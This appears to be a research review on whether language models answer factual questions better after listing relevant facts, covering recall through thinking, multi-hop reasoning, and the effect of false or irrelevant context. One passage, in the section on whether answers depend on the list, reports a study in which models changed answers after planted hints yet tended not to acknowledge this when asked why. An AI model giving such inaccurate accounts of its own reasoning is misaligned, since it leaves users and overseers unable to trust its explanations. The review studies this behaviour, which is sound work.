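The rows add up to slightly less than 100 because they leave out facts that a model got right with thinking even though it had failed the storage tests. These made up less than 1% for each of the seven models.

Across the reasoning models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. For GPT-5, the figures were 64% and 17%. Thinking therefore mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The comparison is imperfect because a model has probably also seen more discussion of the facts it has stored, which gives it more related facts to draw on.

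The researchers considered three ways thinking might help a model answer a question such as where Oasis played their first gig. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight happens to be right. It might let the model infer the answer, since Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Or it might help the model recall the stored fact, for instance by bringing up the band's early history.

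A consistency check ruled out variety as the main explanation for why thinking helps reasoning models. Greater variety can turn no right answers out of eight into one or two, but not three into eight. With thinking, most of the reasoning models more often got a question right nearly every time. Inference is harder to rule out because it also depends on stored facts, but each question needs only one fact, so recall is the simpler explanation.

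In 104 comparisons between formal and conversational versions of questions, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in how often models were right. Text that brings up more of what a model knows seems to help in a way that better phrasing doesn't, at least when the question is already clear.

### Giving the model the first letter

Two studies from late 2026 tested recall by supplying a small piece of the answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models a definition and asked for the word. They counted a word as a failure only if a model missed it in all 21 attempts. The larger Qwen model (72 billion parameters) kept answering "isolationism" to a definition of unilateralism, the belief that a country should manage its foreign relations independently. When told that the word began with *u*, it wrote "unilateralism" in all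 20 attempts. It never did so without the letter or with a wrong one.

Across all the English words that models had failed to name, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again. In Chinese, giving the first character raised it by 30 points. But a letter also narrows the search, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate remembering a word from working out which word fits both the definition and the letter.

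In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply to a factual question with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors across 16 open models. The main results exclude single-token answers, since the hint would give away the whole answer. A random first token lowered accuracy, as did a plausible but wrong one in a check on Llama 3.1, so the gain depended on having the right token. The models also got most of the corrected questions right in some of their own reasoning attempts, which suggests that they already had the facts stored.

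Much of the difficulty is at the start of the answer. A model is least certain when it chooses the first token, and if that token is wrong, the tokens after it continue the wrong answer. The hint fixed about two-thirds of the errors where the correct first token had ranked second to fifth among the model's choices, but less than a third where it had ranked below the top thousand.

A fact list can't offer the same hint, because only someone who knows the answer can supply its first letter. But related facts can plausibly change which first token the model ranks highest. After nine Shah kings, a name from the same family becomes far more likely than "Jitari". If the right token already ranked near the top, a small increase in its probability would be enough. Sok and colleagues also tried searching over possible first characters without knowing the answer, but this gained little because the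 model still ranked its own wrong start higher.

### Which questions and models gained most

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. GPT-5 also gained more on reversed questions (19 points) than on direct ones (12 points), which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

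Gekhman and colleagues found larger gains from reasoning in weaker models, partly because they measured the gain relative to each model's score with reasoning off. A five-point rise is a 50% gain for a model that starts at 10%, but only a 10% gain for one that starts at 50%. Weaker models also have more to recover. In the table above, thinking recovered 19.2% of all facts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.0% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but each model recovered the same share, 42%, of the stored facts it had failed to recall.

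Gekhman and colleagues found that a trace helped no more on complex questions than on simple ones, even though it can break a complex question into steps. This supports their view that the models were mostly recalling facts, not working through the question.

Thinking recovered the smallest share for the weakest models in Calderon and colleagues' study, which is an exception to the pattern. The Gemma 3 models and GPT-4.1 weren't trained to write reasoning traces, so the researchers gave them a chain-of-thought prompt. The three larger Gemma models became more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right nearly every time, as would happen if their guesses became more varied. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The researchers suggest that recall may improve only in models trained to think before answering, but the model families also differ in size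 and training data, so the experiment can't show that this training is the cause. *Beyond Reasoning* found similarly uneven results with a chain-of-thought prompt on its three small models.

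## How a model gets from listed facts to an answer

Even if every fact a model lists is true, the model may still have to link two of them, compare them or add something the list leaves out before it can answer.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example of asking which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. This is a two-hop question because the model needs the result of one lookup to make the next. The middle result, here 86, is called the bridge.

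When a model directly answers which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, the bridge between the two facts, 86, never appears in the text. The model has to find that number and use it within the computation that produces the word "Radon". If it first lists "Tesla died in January 1943 at the age of 86", the number is in its input, and the remaining question is which element has atomic number 86. If the list also contains "Radon has atomic number 86", the model only has to match the two numbers. But a list of true, relevant facts can still omit the bridge. After listing "Tesla was born in 1856" and "An atomic number is a count of protons", the model has nearly as much left to do as when answering directly.

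Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, correctly answered 99.7% of the single lookups in Greenblatt's test. If two linked lookups were no harder than two separate ones, it would get about 99.4% (0.997 × 0.997) of the two-hop questions right. With reasoning, it got 96.8% of the whole test right, including questions with three and four hops. Without reasoning, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions right.

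### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. Researchers measure it by taking the questions for which a model gets every separate lookup right and counting how often it still gets the combined question wrong.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models. In one task, the model must get from a book to its author's birth year, for example from *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to John Boyne to 1971. Averaged over four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. The gap was also smaller for reasoning models, at 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini compared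 with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

A right answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model made both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the country and the actress often appear in the same documents. They therefore dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

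Invented facts rule out such shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. They did well at combining two invented facts when they wrote out the steps.

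Greenblatt used real facts but chose questions with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without written reasoning.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60 | 34 |

The gap is closing, though every model was at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the help of filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, they scored 17% and 46% on two-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt forced the start of its reply and marked any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its score.

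Models are much better at recalling two facts independently than at using one to look up the other. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of questions right when it had to add two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

### Why a written bridge is easier to use

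A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts to see where in the stack the two hops happen. Its training data included every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations.

The model learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the fact needed for the second lookup had also been the second lookup in some training combination. Otherwise it stayed near chance, although it could state that fact on its own. By the fifth layer, it had found the bridge, the entity that links the two facts. The layers above then had to look up the second fact, but for single facts they had only learned to output an answer that the lower layers had already found.

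When the researchers redesigned the model so that its output went through the same layers a second time, it could answer the questions it had failed. Writing the bridge down should have a similar effect in an ordinary model. Once "86" is a token in the input, it is processed from the first layer, so the layers that look up facts can use it. This explanation of larger models' failures is plausible but not demonstrated, because an eight-layer model trained on symbols is very different from a commercial one.

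Models seem to answer some two-hop questions without first identifying the intermediate fact. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the director's name in its internal activity beforehand. The model had apparently learned to link the film directly to the year.

A model can have the relevant facts in its context and still fail to combine them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models of up to 8 billion parameters the birth years of three people, then told them that each of three other people shared a birth year with one of the first three. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob shared her birth year, the models had to answer 1987 for Bob. They scored at least 99.1% when the text stated the year directly, but on these two-hop questions nearly all of them scored within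 five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Transformers, the standard type of language model, reached about 50% at 8 billion parameters, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All of these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

A much stronger model, Opus 4.5, does far better. Greenblatt gave it tables of every fact it might need, such as the physics Nobel laureate for each year, and had it answer without reasoning. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it had scored below 31% on two-hop questions. Matching strings in a table is easier than recalling facts, which is the advantage a good fact list offers. With a small model, it is safer to let the answering step include some reasoning.

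### Comparing and classifying stored facts

Even a question about one stored fact can be hard to answer directly. In *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained a small model on them until it could recall almost all of their birth dates and university subjects. They then trained it on questions that require a simple operation on those facts, such as whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even month. The training questions covered up to half of the people, and the test questions covered the other half.

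In one version, half of the training examples included a written hint before the answer, such as "October" for Anya. The table shows accuracy after training on 50,000 people. Each subject has an invented "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, and "remainder" is what is left after dividing that score by five.

| Question | Guessing | Trained without hints | Trained with hints, answering directly | Trained with hints, writing the hint first |
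|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Who has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Remainder of the subject's score | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Whose subject is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference between two subjects' scores | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

When the model answered without first writing the relevant fact, it needed far more examples than the task should require. It only had to sort twelve months into odd and even, yet training on examples about 10,000 people brought its accuracy to just 75.9%. Training it to write the fact first barely helped when it later had to answer directly, so the benefit comes from writing the fact, not from having learned to reason about it.

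Most of the remaining errors came from recalling the wrong month. After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always answered correctly from a right month and guessed after a wrong one, its accuracy would be 0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5, or 95.5%. Its measured accuracy was 94.2%, which suggests that on questions like these, the model almost always answers correctly once it has written the correct fact.

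GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in 2023. It could give the celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but when asked directly which of two born between 1900 and 1950 was older, it was right 71.1% of the time. For those born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could, however, tell whether two small numbers in the prompt had an even sum without writing the sum.

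This weakness doesn't seem permanent. According to *Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?*, Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers can learn to compare stored facts without written steps. The high scores of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on sums of two remembered numbers also suggest this, since a sum requires both facts at once.

### When the answer is on the page and the reply is wrong

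Real questions are messier than invented biographies. In Sun and colleagues' TriviaQA test, UL2's attempts divide as follows.

| | Reply right | Reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation contained the answer | 33.60% | 7.87% |
| Recitation lacked the answer | 12.10% | 46.44% |

When the answer was in the passage, UL2 got the question right 81% of the time (33.60 out of 41.47) and OPT about 75% of the time. Some of the misses may be understandable, because a passage can contain the right name without making clear that it is the answer.

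UL2 was right 81% of the time when the passage contained the answer and 21% of the time when it didn't. Correct answers that were missing from the passage made up more than a quarter of all its correct answers, and they must have come from the weights or a lucky guess. The gap between 81% and 21% also overstates how much the passages helped. A model is most likely to recite the answer to a question it knows well, and it might have answered many of those questions correctly without reciting a passage first.

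Small models can fail even with all the relevant facts. Yu and colleagues gave 7- and 8-billion-parameter models the materials of the objects in the shared-materials test, and the models still barely beat chance. In one question, a model has to compare the materials of dental braces with those of a trash can and a war flag, then pick the object that does *not* match. The answer is the flag, because braces and trash cans can both contain metal and plastic. These models may have been unable to make that comparison, and a list of facts would not give them that ability.

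### Supplied text can displace stored knowledge

A list can also make a model neglect facts that aren't on it. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested this with six models from that year, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. For each model, they kept only facts it had already answered correctly. They then wrote text that stood in one of four relations to the stored fact. If the stored fact is that the Earth is spherical, the text could be:

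- supportive, repeating that the Earth is spherical
- complementary, saying that someone called Z-man was born on Earth, with a question about the shape of the planet where Z-man was born
- conflicting, saying that the Earth is flat
- irrelevant, saying that the Earth orbits the sun

Supportive text made little difference, as expected. When the text conflicted with a model's stored fact and the instruction was neutral, few models other than o1 stuck with the stored fact in more than 10% of cases.

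The complementary case is the closest to an incomplete fact list, since the text gives one of the two facts and the model has stored the other. The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often four of the models chose "unknown" on biology questions about invented organisms, rounded to whole percentages. The neutral instruction was to combine the text with their own knowledge. The stronger instruction added that the text was not sufficient.

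| Model | No text | One fact, neutral instruction | One fact, stronger instruction | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 66 | 46 | 35 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 60 | 27 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 63 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 81 | 74 | 29 |

Every model except o1 answered "unknown" more often when given one true and useful fact than when given no text. Without text, the models could often infer something from an organism's name, but they stopped doing so once they had text to consult. The researchers read 200 of Llama 3.1 70B's replies to questions it had answered correctly without the fact but missed with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options and claimed to lack the necessary knowledge.

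Irrelevant text had a similar effect. With such text in the prompt, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50.38% of a set of factual questions that it could answer from memory. That share fell to 0.53% when the prompt told it to write out its own knowledge first. The instruction worked because the model then had the stored fact written out alongside the supplied text.

A fact list that covers half the question may therefore be worse than none. In the Tesla example, a list with Tesla's age at death but nothing about radon could lead a model to treat the chemical element as unknown, though it can easily name element 86. The risk is probably greatest in a two-instance design, where the list looks like text from outside. Yu and colleagues told the second instance to use "common sense and the information". This resembles Cheng and colleagues' neutral instruction, which was not enough for most models. Telling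 the model that the list may be incomplete and asking it to add missing facts before it answers should work better. The only reasoning model in that study, o1, rarely had trouble with irrelevant text (it answered "unknown" 6.12% of the time under the neutral instruction), so the problem may be smaller for the reasoning models of 2026.

### Does the answer depend on the list?

A list can come before an answer without causing it. The usual test is to change what the model wrote and see whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025) gives a way to measure this for reasoning traces, which applies equally to a fact list. If *k* is the list, *k*′ is the same list with one statement replaced by a false one, and *y* is the original answer to question *x*, the dependence on that statement is

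log *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*′)

If changing a statement cuts the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the result is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability stays the same, the result is zero, and the answer didn't depend on that statement.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting or altering a single step of a reasoning trace had no meaningful effect on the answer in the vast majority of cases, because the trace gave the same information elsewhere. So an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored its trace. A short fact list has less repetition, so each statement probably matters more.

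Deleting all the text a model writes before its answer is a cruder test and can exaggerate how much the answer depends on that text. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that reasons about whether to intervene in a situation or hold back. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the changes therefore came from disrupting the format the model was used to. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning consistently moved decisions back towards the originals, so the content did have a modest influence.

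Inserting text into a model's reasoning is a more direct test of whether the reasoning affects the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed a hint at the start of a model's own reasoning trace and let the model continue. The question stayed the same, so a changed answer could be attributed to the hint. The hints did change answers, and the models tended not to acknowledge this when asked why. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a navigation model's written reasoning with reasoning that described the scene accurately but reached the wrong conclusion. The model's decisions got worse, though slightly less than when every scene received the same fixed trace.

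The answer depends on the list more for some questions than for others. Opus 4.5 gets most two-hop questions wrong without writing anything first and nearly all right with reasoning, so those answers must depend on what it writes. On an easy trivia question, the answer may be the same with any list or none. A user can check by removing the statement that should decide the question, then giving the question and the rest of the list to a fresh instance. If the answer doesn't change, it came from the weights or from something else on the list.

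## When the listed facts are false or irrelevant

Models mostly use a false statement on a fact list the same way they use a true one. Suppose a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. If the list gives his age as 85 instead of 86, the model can match the number to an element correctly and still answer astatine instead of radon. The correct age may be in the model's weights, but models mostly build on the statements in their input.

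### Statements that changed an answer

In their 2021 study of generated knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues asked two experts to judge whether statements that GPT-3 wrote for T5 were true, and whether they helped, harmed or did neither. The researchers sampled up to 50 statements each from NumerSense and QASC, choosing only ones that had changed T5's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They didn't tell the experts which way the answer had changed.

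The raters judged 83% of the statements true. They rated 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer as helpful and 39% of those that had misled T5 as harmful. Of these harmful statements, 86% were false.

That last figure rests on very few cases. The published percentages imply that about 29% of the sample, or at most 29 statements, had misled T5, and 39% of 29 is about 11. The two raters also agreed only moderately. The 83% applies only to statements that changed an answer, and those that didn't were slightly less accurate.

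The raters found 21% of the statements that misled T5 helpful and 40% neutral, so most of them looked harmless to people. Only about a third of the misleading statements were both false and harmful (39% × 86%). The max rule, which depends only on how confident T5 becomes, probably explains many of the others.

### False facts in reasoning traces

Gekhman and colleagues ran a much larger audit on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reused the facts they had extracted from 100 reasoning traces per question for their priming experiments. The same model, now with web search, judged each fact separately. The researchers discarded traces that had no facts or had facts the search couldn't settle. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if any were false. The table shows how often each kind of trace led to the right answer, in percent.

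| Test | Clean traces | Traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Some of this gap comes from the difficulty of the questions. A model asked about an obscure person is more likely both to make up facts and to miss the answer, even if neither causes the other. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean traces with traces containing a false fact. They kept questions with at least 10 traces of each kind and dropped those that the model always or never got right. They plotted the model's accuracy on each question in clean traces against its accuracy in traces with a false fact, and fitted a line.

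If false facts made no difference, the slope would be 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, so a question answered correctly 60% of the time after clean traces would be answered correctly about 50% of the time after traces with a false fact. On both tests, there were about 15% fewer right answers after traces with a false fact, compared with 36% and 55% fewer in the pooled figures, so question difficulty accounts for more than half of the original gap.

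Even the smaller gap may be overstated. The accuracy for a question can rest on as few as 10 clean traces, and the resulting random error flattens a fitted line. The search-based checker was also told to mark a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it may have counted obscure truths as errors. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample of 20 can't rule out an error rate above 10%.

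A false fact and a wrong answer can also have the same cause. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it will list false facts and then give a wrong answer. To find out whether false facts cause wrong answers, researchers have to insert false facts into the list and see whether the answers change.

### Planting a false statement

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 questions. In a second condition, the model answered the question and then saw the false sentence in the next message. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the text might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

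| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The models, including two recent and strong ones, followed a single false sentence in almost every answer. They would have answered some questions wrong anyway, since even GPT-5.5 answered only 62% correctly without the sentence. But the models also followed it on well-known facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 98.7% of the time for the best-known third of the subjects.

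A two-instance design resembles the condition with the false sentence alone, because the second instance reads the list before giving any answer. Answering first helped most with well-known subjects. After stating its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 71.7% of the time for these subjects, compared with 95.3% for the least-known third. This is a problem for fact lists, because a model is most likely to write something false about subjects it knows little about, where it is also most likely to follow a false statement.

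The warning worked far better for the three closed models than for Llama and DeepSeek. It would be easy to add to the answering step, but every sentence in the experiment was false, so the results don't show how many true, useful facts a model would ignore after the warning.

Smaller models do no better with misleading passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave such passages to three small open models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families. Of 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the false name in the passage, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right. With a correct passage, the same models got 53% to 73% of the questions right.

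### Critical errors and incidental ones

An earlier evaluation seems to point the other way. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, concluded that relevance and coherence matter more to the final answer than small factual mistakes. Their framework, CONNER, scores a passage of background knowledge on six measures:

- **Factuality:** whether evidence from a search supports the passage. A separate model judges each sentence, and the passage gets the score of its worst sentence.
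- **Relevance:** how well the passage matches the question, according to a ranking model trained on Bing searches.
- **Coherence:** how fluent the sentences are and how well they follow one another.
- **Informativeness:** how improbable the passage is for GPT-2, an older model that stands in for common knowledge.
- **Helpfulness:** how much the passage helps a model produce the correct answer.
- **Validity:** whether the model's final answer agrees with the correct one.

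To calculate helpfulness, the researchers take the model's loss on the correct answer, which is lower when the model finds that answer more probable. If *L*(*k*) is the loss with passage *k*, and *L*₀ is the average loss with randomly chosen passages, then

helpfulness = max(0, 1 − *L*(*k*) / *L*₀)

A passage that cuts the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25, and one that helps no more than a random passage scores 0.

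For 500 questions from Natural Questions, the researchers compared passages that three language models wrote from zero-shot prompts with passages that a trained search system retrieved from Wikipedia.

| Source of the passage | Factual (%) | Relevance | Valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 97.78 | 0.75 | 36.86 |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40 | 0.68 | 32.47 |
| LLaMA | 94.20 | 0.73 | 42.00 |
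| ChatGPT | 83.63 | 0.85 | 43.35 |

ChatGPT's passages contained more errors than the Wikipedia ones but led to more valid answers. To explain this, Chen and colleagues measured how closely each feature of a passage tracked the quality of the answer. They used Somers' D, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.15 means that when two passages differ in factuality, the more factual one leads to the better answer 15 percentage points more often than to the worse one.

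All the correlations were weak. For retrieved passages, relevance had a correlation of 0.24 with helpfulness and 0.19 with validity, while factuality had 0.10 and 0.04. For model-written passages, factuality had the higher correlations, 0.14 with helpfulness and 0.15 with validity, compared with −0.05 and −0.02 for relevance. On a second test, which used conversations about Wikipedia topics, factuality was again the best predictor of validity for model-written text, with a correlation of 0.24.

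The conclusion about relevance therefore applies mainly to search results, which are nearly always true but often irrelevant. For example, when a question asked for the name of rain, sleet or snow that contains a high concentration of acids, the search system returned an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the model answered "icy rain". A fact list is more like a model-written passage, and for those the study's figures suggest that factuality matters more than relevance.

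Chen and colleagues also show that a passage can contain mistakes and still lead to the right answer. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA correctly named Billy Hill, then added that the "American singer Benny Goodman" recorded it in 1936 (Goodman was a clarinettist and bandleader) and described later cover versions. Despite the errors, the final answer was Billy Hill. FLAN-T5 wrote a single sentence that wrongly credited Irving Berlin, and the final answer was Irving Berlin.

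Neither study separates errors in facts the answer depends on from errors in irrelevant facts. CONNER gives the LLaMA passage the score of its worst sentence, and Gekhman and colleagues count a trace as hallucinated if it contains even one false fact, whether about a songwriter or a cover version. Mixing the two kinds of error would make the overall relationship between false facts and wrong answers weak, even if every relevant error led to a wrong answer. The sentences planted in the 2026 work were all relevant errors, since each stated a wrong answer to the question, and they nearly always decided the model's answer.

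### Rare subjects, long lists and weak writers

Errors are more likely when the subject is rare. Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to sort topics by popularity and found that LLaMA's statements were less reliable on the less popular ones. This limits the technique, because models most need help recalling facts about rare subjects.

LLaMA's longer passages contained a larger share of errors. Adding worked examples to the prompt usually made passages longer and less accurate, and on Natural Questions it cut LLaMA's factuality from 94.2% to 89.0%. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for concise knowledge.

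Longer lists are also more likely to contain a false statement. If each statement has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is 77% for a list of 5, 60% for a list of 10, and 36% for a list of 20. If the answer depends on only one statement, errors in the others don't affect it, but under the max rule a false statement can decide the answer.

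Listing facts before answering can be useless if a weak model writes them. With worked examples in its prompt, the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 wrote passages with a helpfulness score of 0, no better than random text. Larger models didn't always write more accurate passages, but their passages consistently led to better answers.

### True but irrelevant statements

Even true statements can make a model's answers worse. The 2021 random-sentence control showed this with T5, and several 2026 studies found the same problem in much stronger models.

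Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added a short irrelevant passage, typically 37 words, to each of 60 graduate-level economics problems. Across 38 models, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% to about 46%. All but one model did worse, and the largest drop was 27.3 points. Reasoning models lost as much as the others. Asking for a complete explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the loss caused by the irrelevant passage. The models also rated the problems with the extra passage as easier.

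These are hard problems with a single derivation, and Akimitsu wrote the passages to look relevant. A statement that is obviously off topic probably does less harm. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Lost in the Noise*, adding either a random document or a look-alike distractor, which a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows percentage accuracy on MuSiQue, a test that requires linking several facts.

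| Model | No added text | Random document | Look-alike distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

The look-alike distractors are more like a bad fact list, since a language model wrote them with the question in view. A list that covers the right people and places but omits the fact needed to answer the question would look much the same. With distractors in the prompt, longer reasoning was also associated with lower accuracy.

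In a one-prompt design, the irrelevant text is the model's own, which may make it harder to ignore. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text into the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. In one example, the trace for a problem about a polynomial opens with thoughts about photosynthesis. The larger models recognised almost every such thought as irrelevant when asked, but usually continued it when it appeared in their own trace. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it had continued with the irrelevant topic in 28 of them.

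An instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text helped more, especially when that text was an incorrect solution, but accuracy reached only about half its normal level. A trace about another problem is a more extreme distraction than a stray fact, so a fact list would probably reduce accuracy less.

### A model's own passage against a retrieved one

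Users often have both a list of facts from the model and a document from a search, and the two may disagree. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested such conflicts with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all since surpassed. For each question, a model wrote one passage and a search system retrieved another of about the same length from Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions where exactly one of the two passages led the model to the right answer, then gave it both in random order.

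On Natural Questions, GPT-4 was given both its own passage and one from Wikipedia. It answered 91.34% of questions correctly when only its own passage was correct (1,120 questions) and 17.69% when only the Wikipedia passage was (763 questions), or about 1,158 in total. With only its own passage, it would have got 1,120 right, so adding the Wikipedia passages gained about 38 correct answers out of a possible 763.

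When the answer GPT-3.5 gave without a passage matched neither its own passage nor the Wikipedia one, it still followed its own 67.83% of the time and Wikipedia's 12.91%, so agreement with what the model already believed doesn't explain the preference. The researchers found two better explanations. Generated passages repeat more of the question's wording, and the preference grew with that difference. Generated passages are also complete, whereas search systems cut articles into pieces. When the researchers cut off the generated passages in the same way, the preference shrank but didn't disappear.

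The models also preferred passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly than their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed those figures and found that the extra preference for a model's own passage was 0.148 on the study's scale, where 1 means always following the generated text. But a model's own passage repeats claims the model would make anyway, so this comparison can't separate a preference for the model's own writing from agreement with the passage's content.

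A different experiment, which Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, avoids that problem because a person and several models described the same product, paper or film from the same facts. Żatuchin found in those data that models strongly preferred model-written descriptions, but favored their own by only a further 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 3.4 points. Choosing between product descriptions is easier than settling a factual conflict, but the result suggests that giving the list to a different model wouldn't remove the preference for model-written text.

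### Selecting traces and passages

One remedy is to generate several lists and discard the bad ones. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with their 100 traces per question. They calculated the percentage of right answers they would get by choosing a trace at random from all the traces, from only those that stated facts, or from only those whose facts had all passed the search check. They left out questions for which any of these groups was empty.

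| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

More than half the gain came from requiring traces to state facts, whether or not the facts were correct. This step needs only a model that can tell whether a trace contains a factual statement. Checking the facts added another 1.1 to 1.4 points but took a web search for every fact, and a user who can search would normally look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding models during training for reasoning that states correct facts.

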